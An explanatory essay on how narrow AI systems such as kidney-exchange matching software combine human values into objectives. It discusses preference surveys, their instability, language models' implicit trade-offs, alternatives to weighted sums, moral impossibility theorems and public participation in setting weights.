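Someone with kidney failure may have a relative who would give them a kidney but has the wrong blood type. A kidney exchange looks for swaps between such pairs. If Ana's husband can donate to Ben, and Ben's sister can donate to Ana, both patients get a transplant. Exchanges usually limit a swap to two to four pairs because all the operations have to happen at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own relative has a kidney. An exchange can also start a chain with a volunteer who donates to a stranger, whose relative then donates to somebody else, and so on.

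Software chooses the swaps because there are too many combinations for people to check. According to *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), most exchanges give each possible transplant a weight, which a committee often sets ad hoc. Freedman and colleagues wanted to derive the weights from people's moral judgements instead.

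The researchers first asked 100 people on an online work platform to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came up 53 and 5 times, and general health 44 and 9 times. They kept these three attributes and dropped the rest, including dependants (18 and 5) and criminal record (9 and 4).

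This method favours whatever comes to mind first. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. Freedman and colleagues also point out that many more people might have wanted to consider a criminal record if asked about it directly.

Each attribute then had two possible values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight imaginary patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people chose which patient in each pair should get the kidney.

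### From choices to scores

The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest. If two patients have scores *p*₁ and *p*₂:

Probability that a person chooses patient 1 = *p*₁ ÷ ( *p*₁ + *p*₂ )

Suppose 80 out of 100 people choose the first patient. Only the ratio of the scores matters, so we can set the first patient's score to 1. The second patient's score must then be 0.25, because 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 80%. With more than two patients, the scores usually can't match every result exactly, so the software finds the scores that fit best overall.

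| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | In remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | In remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | In remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | In remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

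Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version that scores each attribute separately. In that version, being 70 instead of 30 multiplies a patient's score by 0.09, frequent drinking by 0.13, and past cancer by 0.29. Age lowers the score more than drinking does, but drinking and cancer together (0.04) lower it more than age. The study's table appears to list these scores in a different order from the patients, which makes cancer look worse than drinking. Sorting the scores by patient ID number removes the contradiction.

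The scores show how many people would choose one patient over another, but they are easy to misread as showing how much more people value one life than another. The top patient's score is more than four times the next one's, which means that about 81% of people would choose the first over the second. It doesn't mean that they consider saving the first patient four times as important. The Moral Machine results have the same limitation.

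### Only for breaking ties

Nobody in the survey had to choose between one patient and two, so the researchers thought it would be wrong to use the scores for such decisions. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, based only on medical compatibility. Among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it then picks the one with the highest total score. The program would therefore never give up a three-way swap for a two-way swap between patients whom the public prefers.

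A tie can still involve several patients, and then the size of the scores might matter. For example, one set of swaps might treat the most popular and least popular patients, while another treats two young, light-drinking patients with past cancer. The totals are 1.003 and 0.473, so the first set would be chosen. If the scores instead fell in small equal steps from 1 to 0.993, the totals would be 1.993 and 1.998, and the second set would be chosen. Freedman and colleagues tried these equal steps in a simulation and found that they made very little difference to who got matched. Such reversals must therefore be rare or cancel each other out.

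Using the scores at all greatly changed which patients were matched. The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, assuming that half of all matches would fall through. The program matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. Every type of patient had roughly that chance without them, but when they were used, the most popular type was nearly twice as likely to be matched as the least popular.

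Almost all of this effect fell on pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. As with lungs, type O patients need a type O donor, and AB donors can give only to AB patients. Easier pairs found a match at about the same high rate with or without the scores. The scores therefore greatly reduced the chance of a match for a 70-year-old heavy drinker with blood type O, but barely changed it for one with type AB. The penalty for drinking depended on blood type because ties mostly occur where kidneys are scarce, although the people surveyed never said that it should.

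The researchers consider the study a proof of concept and don't recommend using these weights. They would want patients, donors and surgeons to help set real ones. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), drops the single set of weights. Its software learns the range of people's preferences and draws new weights from that range as it matches patients. If a third of people would ignore drinking, their view could then decide some of the matches instead of being averaged with everyone else's. But a patient's chances would depend partly on whose view the software happened to draw.

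### The same question on another day

All of this assumes that people would give the same answers if asked again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, using similar questions about kidneys. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes in a different order.

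When one patient was clearly the better choice, people gave the same answer at least 99% of the time. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, they departed from their usual answer to three controversial questions 12% to 14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18% across both studies, but its tables show nothing above 14%. Someone who answered a question 20 times by flipping a coin would depart from their more common answer about 41% of the time, roughly three times as often. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six questions.

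The inconsistency doesn't seem to come from carelessness. On the controversial questions, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. They were least consistent when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients about equally. This is a problem for anyone trying to learn how much weight people give each attribute, because close calls reveal the most about those weights. Nearly everybody prefers a patient who is better off on every attribute, however they weigh the attributes, so easy questions reveal very little.

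Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Models of an imaginary person who always followed a fixed rule agreed on 89%, because 60 answers are too few to recover a rule exactly. The real difference between people is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, which made them more precise.

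*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people about kidney allocation more than once, over a period of time, so that their answers are more likely to reflect deeply held views than passing ones. This works if people have a settled view that they sometimes fail to express, but less well if the view itself is changing.

People's moral preferences seem both to change over time and to contain noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed 6% to 20% of their answers to repeated questions, depending on the question. About half of them answered fairly consistently and tended to rely on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. Another 153 were inconsistent and kept changing how much weight they gave each attribute. Models trained on each of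 these people's own choices made errors 16 percentage points more often than models of the steadiest group, and the errors generally grew over time.

A person may start by weighing eight attributes and end by weighing three. Software should learn from the earlier answers if the person got tired, but from the later ones if practice helped them work out what they care about. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone which answers to use, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

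### When people would rather not choose

Surveys like Freedman's also force people to pick a patient even if they would prefer not to. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also choose a coin flip. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%.

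Many people who hesitate between two patients evidently lean towards one of them, but less strongly than people who answer without hesitating. In the group that had to choose, the less popular patients got 17% of the votes. In the group that could ask for a coin flip, they got only 11% of the votes when the coin flips were left out. Researchers often assume that people hesitate only between options they consider equal. If so, the people who wanted a coin flip would split evenly when forced to choose, and the less popular patients would get about 23% of the votes instead of 17%.

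McElfresh and colleagues list other reasons for hesitating. People may think that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, or that each is better in some respect. Some don't want to play God. An exchange that breaks ties using forced choices treats all these people as if they had a firm opinion. If it let them abstain, it would have to decide what an abstention means, and that decision could affect which patient gets the kidney.

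### Rules of thumb

A weighted sum may also misdescribe how people think. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Half used thresholds or similar rules. One cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, reasoning that a child who loses a parent suffers enormously with or without a sibling. A model that gives each dependant the same weight would misrepresent this person's view, because it counts a second dependant as much as the first.

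Another participant looked first at the years of life a transplant would add, and considered dependants only if the patients would gain a similar number of years. This is strict priority with slack, which the participant apparently came up with unaided. Others added up points for each patient, which is close to a weighted sum. Many said that setting weights was closest to their own method, but they could say only which attributes mattered more, not how much more. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about an attribute during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life.

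*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that first learns how a person simplifies each attribute, for instance by reducing the number of dependants to "none" or "some", and then combines the results. It predicted choices about kidneys at least as well as earlier models. A model less faithful to how the person decides can sometimes predict equally well, which is a reason not to rely on accuracy alone. Two models may give the same answers for ordinary patients but different answers for a patient with six children, and a doctor who wants to check the reasoning needs to see the rule the person actually used.

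### Learning the four principles

Hospital ethicists commonly work with four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Autonomy means respecting patients' informed decisions, beneficence means doing them good, non-maleficence means not harming them, and justice means distributing care fairly. Beauchamp and Childress did not rank the principles, so a doctor has to weigh them in each case, and software has to be programmed or trained to do the same.

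In 2006 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described MedEthEx, a program for deciding whether a doctor should accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The program takes ratings from −2 to +2 for how far each option satisfies or violates autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence. It learned a general rule from a handful of cases on which ethicists agreed. Under this rule, the doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or seriously fail to do good.

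Suppose a patient with a dangerous infection refuses antibiotics out of an irrational fear of medicine. Under the rule, the doctor should try again to persuade them, because the refusal is not fully autonomous and the harm is severe. If the patient refuses because of a religious belief they have held for years, the doctor should accept the decision, even if the patient will die. Full autonomy therefore works as a constraint, and harm and benefit count only when a decision is not fully autonomous. The rule is clear and easy to check, but most of the difficulty lies in the ratings it depends on, since somebody still has to judge whether a frightened patient's decision is fully autonomous.

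METHAD, software that Lukas Meier, Alice Hein and colleagues described in 2022, starts from facts about the patient, including whether they can make decisions, what they want, and how a treatment would affect the length and quality of their life. These facts feed into a network in which each factor raises or lowers others, producing a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the software recommends the treatment. The researchers collected cases with ethicists' verdicts and used a search method modelled on evolution to find connection strengths that reproduced those verdicts. METHAD agreed with the ethicists in most cases, but less often in cases not used in training.

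Agreement with experts is a reasonable test when the experts agree with each other. Otherwise, it measures only whose verdicts went into the training data. Both systems also leave out justice, which is defensible when the decision is about one patient's treatment. But a kidney exchange depends most on justice, because giving a kidney to one patient means another patient doesn't get it.

### Exchange rates nobody chose

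A language model can give an opinion on such cases without any of this work, using whatever priorities it learned in training. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, tried to measure these priorities in *Utility Engineering*. They had language models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, then fitted a statistical model similar to Bradley–Terry to their choices.

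The outcomes included different numbers of lives in different countries, so the answers could show how the model ranked the outcomes and also its exchange rate between lives in different countries. If a model is equally likely to save one person in Japan or ten in the United States, its rate is ten to one. The study reported roughly that rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. Its designers probably didn't intend this rate, and no designer would defend it.

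Critics reply that the method creates much of what it measures. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that GPT-4o mostly took a neutral option when they offered one. This is a serious objection to the claim that the model believes one life is worth ten others, and a similar objection applies to forced choices in surveys of people. The finding is less reassuring for anyone who wants a model to rank patients, because a ranking doesn't allow neutral answers. A hospital could leave nationality out of the patient's description, but other details might reveal it, as in lending.

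### Language models as kidney committees

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) put the questions from several of the kidney studies to nine language models. When one patient was better on every attribute, the models nearly always agreed with people. When each patient had some advantage, the models often disagreed with people. On several of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial questions, most models preferred the patient whom most people rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and to how many hours a patient could work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity.

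On Freedman and colleagues' eight patients, every model ranked the same two patients highest and the same two lowest as the public did. For the other four, many models ranked light drinking above youth, while the public did the opposite. Some models gave one trait strict priority. Two DeepSeek models always chose the 30-year-old, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the light drinker. People were more flexible, and by the Bradley–Terry scores, about two-thirds of them would give the kidney to a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks over a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer.

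The models' answers also showed little indecision. In one set of 14 questions, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. Offering a coin flip made little difference, even when it was reworded as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

Dickerson and colleagues see this decisiveness as a fault because it hides real disagreement. They are right if a doctor consults the model for advice, since the doctor should know when a case is close. It is less clearly a fault in software that allocates kidneys. The 17% mostly reflects differences between people, and software that reproduced it would treat identical patients differently from one day to the next.

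Training on human choices helped models predict them. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more from each person. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 14B, rose from 58% to 77%, and from 45% to 66% when a coin flip was also an option. No model could have reached 100%, because people change their own answers to hard questions.

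The trained models learned to answer with a coin flip, but more than 60% of their coin flips came on questions where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the questions where the person had wanted one. A decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that anyone can read, predicted 78% of the forced choices after training on the same data. For a decision with three attributes, the language model was no more accurate and much harder to check.

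## Whether a few values can be combined into one objective

Nobody chose the trade-offs between values that language models apply to kidney patients, but the designers of most other narrow systems set theirs deliberately. Some philosophers and computer scientists think human values don't fit into a single formula, so they doubt that even careful designers can set these trade-offs well.

### The case for a single number

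Suppose a committee can rank all the options a system might face, without ever preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A programmer can then give the worst option 1 point, the next 2 and so on, and software that maximises points will always pick the available option the committee ranks highest. The committee doesn't have to think in points, or believe that a life and a minute are the same kind of thing.

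No committee could rank every possible future of the world, but narrow systems have far fewer options. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, for example, chooses among eleven actions. Designers can also correct their mistakes. The ACAS X team kept revising the system's penalties, and OPTN corrected the US lung score's points for blood type O after six months.

Errors can be corrected only if somebody measures them, which is difficult if the harm appears decades later, as it may for young liver patients. The argument also assumes that the committee can compare every pair of options, that its comparisons are consistent and that it has considered everything important. Critics dispute all three assumptions. A more technical objection applies only to weighted sums.

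### The compromise that no weights select

Suppose a city must choose one of three designs for a junction, and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it serves drivers and pedestrians:

| Design | Drivers | Pedestrians | Total if drivers count for 70% | Total if drivers count for 50% | Largest shortfall from 10 | Product of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers first | 10 | 0 | **7** | **5** | 10 | 0 |
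| Pedestrians first | 0 | 10 | 3 | **5** | 10 | 0 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **6** | **16** |

Suppose one option scores 10 for drivers and 0 for pedestrians, a second scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 4 for both. If drivers have a weight of *w* and pedestrians 1 − *w*, the totals are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weights select the compromise. If the compromise scored 6 for both groups, it would win whenever *w* was between 0.4 and 0.6. In *ParetoChat*, Ceyhan (2026) calls an option "unsupported" if no weighted sum selects it, even though no other option beats it on one value without being worse on another. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to pick extreme solutions.

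Whether this is a fault depends on how often the city makes the choice. If it could alternate between the first two designs every week, drivers and pedestrians would both average 5, which is better for everyone than the compromise. Traffic signals make many decisions a day, so the benefits can be shared over time. But the layout of a junction is permanent, and a patient who is passed over for a liver may die before another is offered.

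Several other formulas can select the compromise. The city could maximise the drivers' score while requiring that pedestrians get at least 3. This rules out the first design, and the compromise is better for drivers than the second. The usual version of this method also adds a tiny multiple of the pedestrians' score to the drivers' score, so that if two designs are equally good for drivers, the software picks the one better for pedestrians.

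The Chebyshev rule measures how far each design falls short of the best available score on each value, multiplies each shortfall by that value's weight, and picks the design whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The compromise wins under this rule when the weight on drivers is between 37.5% and 62.5%. *Divide and Learn* (2026) uses the rule to design computer systems with four competing objectives, because a weighted sum could miss some possible trade-offs.

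People can also state the scores they hope for, such as 3 for each group, and let the software maximise the smallest surplus over those targets. The compromise exceeds both targets by 1, while each of the other designs falls 3 short of one target. Strict priority would choose the compromise only if the city allowed a lot of slack.

Another possibility is to multiply the scores, as in Nash social welfare, a formula described in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024). Its ranking doesn't depend on the units, because measuring one group's benefit in units a tenth as large multiplies every product by ten. This avoids the route planner's problem with minutes and hours. However, the formula needs a meaningful zero, and it gives a score of zero to any option that leaves one group with nothing, however much the others gain.

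Vamplew and colleagues warn that software must apply such formulas to accumulated totals, not to each step. Over two weeks, alternating between the extreme designs gives each group 10 points, for a product of 100, while the compromise gives each group 8 points, for a product of 64. Software that multiplied the scores every week would get zero whenever it favoured one group, so it would always choose the compromise.

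The objection therefore applies to weighted sums in some cases, but not to single objectives in general. Somebody still has to choose numbers such as the minimum score for pedestrians. People can postpone that choice by having the software learn a range of strategies, each best for different priorities, and picking one later. Vamplew and colleagues note that most methods for doing this are efficient only with a few objectives, and that most research considers two to four. That limit would rule out many general-purpose systems but is acceptable for many narrow ones.

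Ceyhan, who works for the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, tested a language model that turns a manager's requests into formulas. The manager looks at each result and asks for changes. When tested on past courier assignments, the model kept using a weighted sum, which can accept some delay in return for other benefits, even though the user repeatedly asked for the shortest possible delivery delay. It gave delay strict priority only after the user asked for "lexicographic optimization", the technical term for this. Ceyhan recommends showing users the formula so that they can catch such mistakes.

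### Populations that can't be ranked consistently

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley goes further and rejects strict objective functions for high-stakes decisions about human lives. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, relies on proofs that some sets of plausible moral principles are incompatible with any consistent ranking. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, compares populations of different sizes. Suppose that a wellbeing of 100 is an extremely happy life, and 1 to 3 is a life barely worth living:

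| Population | Number of people and their wellbeing |
|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 |
| B | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 |
| C | 100 million at 2 |
| D | 100 million at 3 |

B seems no worse than A, because everyone in A becomes slightly happier and the additional people have lives worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because it has the same total wellbeing and shares it equally. D is better than C, because everyone is happier, so D must be better than A. But many people believe that a sufficiently happy population is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If A is such a population, it is at least as good as D, and the ranking is circular.

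No objective function can satisfy all four principles, because D's score would have to be both higher than A's and no higher than A's. Eckersley points out that learning the function from people doesn't solve this. If people hold all four principles, their answers contain the same contradiction, so any complete ranking software learns from them must violate at least one principle.

Eckersley proposes letting the system be uncertain. One version uses a partial order, in which the system can rank one option above another, rank them equally, or leave them unranked. He proves that the system must leave at least two of the comparisons in the circle open, because if it left only one open, the others would settle it.

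In another version, the system gives a probability that one option is better than the other. Every consistent ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of violation must add up to at least 100%. At least one principle must therefore have at least a 25% chance of being violated.

These theorems apply to only some of the decisions made using the value of a statistical life or quality-adjusted life years, though Eckersley says they apply to both measures and so to any software that uses them. The circle depends on B containing 99 million people who don't exist in A. A decision that doesn't affect who will exist involves the same people whatever happens, and the two principles that still apply, about equality and about making everyone happier, don't conflict. Adding up everyone's wellbeing satisfies both. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to ranking patients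 on a waiting list or choosing a path around a cyclist.

How to compare populations with different people in them matters for a health service deciding whether to fund fertility treatment, or an agency whose climate policy will influence who is born over the next century. QALYs and statistical lives were not designed for such comparisons, and a precise figure could hide the problem.

Eckersley anticipates the objection that the theorems don't apply to small systems. He argues that the underlying conflicts already arise in bureaucracies and decision-support software, and cites the incompatible fairness measures that also affect lending. But those measures don't force a circular ranking, because a lender that can't satisfy all of them at once can still rank its models by how far each one falls short.

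A system that uses a partial order also needs a rule for what to do when it can't rank the options. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random or looking for a clearly better option, and admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is a bad choice when a donated lung is deteriorating or two aircraft are converging.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang believes that people often face options they can't rank, even when their choice affects nobody's existence. Her *Human in the Loop!* gives the example of someone choosing between medicine and architecture. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for physicians would settle the matter, but many people would still be torn. Chang concludes that the careers are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable and similar in overall value, but too different for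 either to be better or for both to be equal. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she argues that one thing must be greater than, less than or equal to another in length or weight, but that this doesn't have to be true of value.

A weighted sum cannot represent parity. If two patients are tied on the US lung score, one extra day of predicted survival for one of them decides who gets the lungs. Someone who considered the patients on a par would not think a day made any difference to who should get them.

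Chang thinks that machines should recognise hard choices and leave them to people. On this view, two options being on a par never justifies flipping a coin between them, though other reasons, such as saving time, may. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project led by Chang and funded by a public AI safety grant to change how AI systems handle such decisions.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that software designed to optimise can't recognise hard choices. Listing every option that no other option beats on all values doesn't help, because the list could include options that are easy to reject, such as a signal plan that saves drivers one second but makes pedestrians wait an extra hour.

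Wang suggests running several formulas with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard if they disagree. Suppose reasonable people would give urgency a weight of between 40% and 60%, and the rest to the benefit of a transplant:

| | Urgency | Benefit | Total with 40% on urgency | Total with 60% on urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 80 | 40 | 56 | **64** |
| First patient with slightly more benefit | 80 | 42 | 57.2 | **64.8** |
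| First patient with much more benefit | 80 | 55 | **65** | **70** |
| Second patient | 50 | 70 | 62 | 58 |

Figures in bold are better than the second patient's. The formulas rank the original two patients differently, and they still do after a slight improvement for the first patient, but not after a large one. This reproduces the pattern Chang describes. But somebody still has to choose the range of weights, and small differences matter again near its edges. For example, if the first patient's benefit were 50, one more point would turn a hard choice into an easy one.

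Wang is less convinced that machines should hand hard choices to people. Ordinary software has never been able to identify hard choices, and people have mostly been content with that software. A car that asked its passenger to resolve every difficult trade-off would be useless and probably dangerous. There is more time to decide who receives an organ, but Boerstler and colleagues found that people sometimes change their answers to hard questions about kidney patients.

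For most narrow systems, it makes more sense for people to make the hard choice when they set the rules. Wang describes research in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donor livers in the United States. They plotted the trade-offs between total deaths, regional inequality and transport distance to show which policies were worse than another policy on every measure. Policymakers could then choose among the rest, and the software would apply their choice to every patient without consulting them each time. The drawback is that their choice also decides cases the policymakers haven't thought of.

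Chang holds that a person can resolve a hard choice by committing to some feature of one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) add that this is politically difficult for a public system, because it affects many people, who may want to commit to different things. They therefore want those people to have ways to object while developers are designing and training the system, and after it is in use.

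### When one value is missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that human values are numerous and complex, and that leaving out just one can ruin the result. In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind with nearly every human value except a dislike of repetition. It might fill the future with a single wonderful experience, repeated forever. He compares leaving out a value to getting one digit of a phone number wrong, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

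An optimiser will give up any amount of something its formula leaves out for a tiny gain in something the formula includes. This can happen in narrow systems too, which is why engineers don't let traffic-signal software shorten the yellow light. With that limit in place, the software doesn't need a model of why people value safety. Limiting a system's options can therefore make up for values missing from its formula.

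The phone number is a poor comparison for most of these systems, because a missing value often harms a particular group while the overall results look good. The UK liver score's five-year limit mainly disadvantages younger patients, yet the score performed well in its designers' simulation. Using cost to measure medical need disadvantages people who get too little care, and counting only vehicles disadvantages pedestrians.

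Limiting a program's options doesn't always protect the values its formula leaves out. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied could choose from only 15 prices, yet they learned to overcharge. Their formula left out the customers' interests, which every price affected. A better test is how much the available options could harm a value missing from the formula. A route planner that only recommends roads can do little to endanger a cyclist, but if it also drove the car, its formula would need to include the cyclist's safety.

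Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about systems powerful enough to reshape the world, and it is much stronger for those systems. It still gives designers of a narrow system a good reason to reconsider the list of values whenever they give the software more options.

### Learning the value systems of a society

Some researchers hope to learn value systems from people instead of writing them down. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) assume that a society has several value systems. Their software learns from people's comparisons of options, both on each value separately and overall. It finds one shared meaning for each value, sorts people into groups and gives each group its own weights for the values.

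The researchers judge the result partly by its representativeness, the average share of people's stated preferences that their group's weights reproduce. Suppose 60% of travellers care mainly about time and 40% mainly about money. If one set of weights reproduces 90% of the first group's preferences and 60% of the second's, its representativeness is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. Giving each group its own weights might raise this to 90%.

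Giving each person their own weights could raise it further but would produce many nearly identical value systems, so the researchers also measure conciseness, the share of comparisons on which the two most similar value systems disagree. They tested the method on real choices between train routes and examined whether the groups reflected the purpose of people's trips, such as shopping or business.

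*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar approach to sequences of decisions. In related work on individuals, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated drivers on a road network based on Shanghai's and found that correlations between values made the weights harder to learn. For example, if the fastest route also uses the least fuel, a driver who takes it may care about either speed or fuel.

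All of these models combine values in a weighted sum, so they are easy to interpret but can't represent somebody who would choose the compromise design for the junction. The 2025 paper acknowledges that some values may be incommensurable, leaving people with no preference, but its formal definition requires each person to rank every pair of options, so people can say that they are indifferent but not that two options are on a par. Wang similarly argues that a choice alone can't show whether somebody preferred an option or picked it arbitrarily. Software trained on such choices could learn a precise exchange rate that the person doesn't have.

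Even accurate weights for each group may not determine what a system should do. A route planner can serve each traveller differently, but a traffic signal has to use the same timings for everyone at the junction, and patients on a waiting list have to be ranked in a single order.

### Who sets the weights

If reasonable people disagree about the weights, it matters who chooses them. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that most technical discussions imagine one person and one machine, while real systems affect many people with different values. They recommend consulting those people early, while designers can still change the system or decide not to build it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argues that the aim should be to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, not to identify the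 one true morality.

David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) examines how the United States revised its rules for allocating donor kidneys, which took about a decade. An early proposal relied heavily on the years of life a transplant would add, which favoured younger patients. Patients objected, and there were doubts about whether it was legal to disadvantage older people, so the designers limited this advantage. Under the rules that took effect in 2014, patients with the longest expected survival got priority for only the best fifth of kidneys. Robinson describes public participation, openness about the rules, forecasts of their effects and later audits as ways to make software that makes such decisions more accountable.

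Vamplew and colleagues note that a formula meant to represent everybody may reflect only average preferences and neglect minorities, and that consulting people or holding a vote takes time. Public consultations also tend to attract people who are organised and well informed. According to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, a summary by the research group MINT, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing and training on human feedback don't give AI systems enough political legitimacy on questions where people reasonably disagree.

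The dispute over the US lung score shows why it still matters how weights are chosen. Patient groups objected both to the new weight on efficiency and to OPTN's failure to consult them first. An open debate might have produced the same weight, but the patients who lost priority could have argued against it before it took effect.

A fair process is most useful when several answers are defensible and less useful for finding factual errors. OPTN consulted patients and doctors before introducing the lung score, but did not discover that the score was harming people with blood type O until their transplant rate fell.
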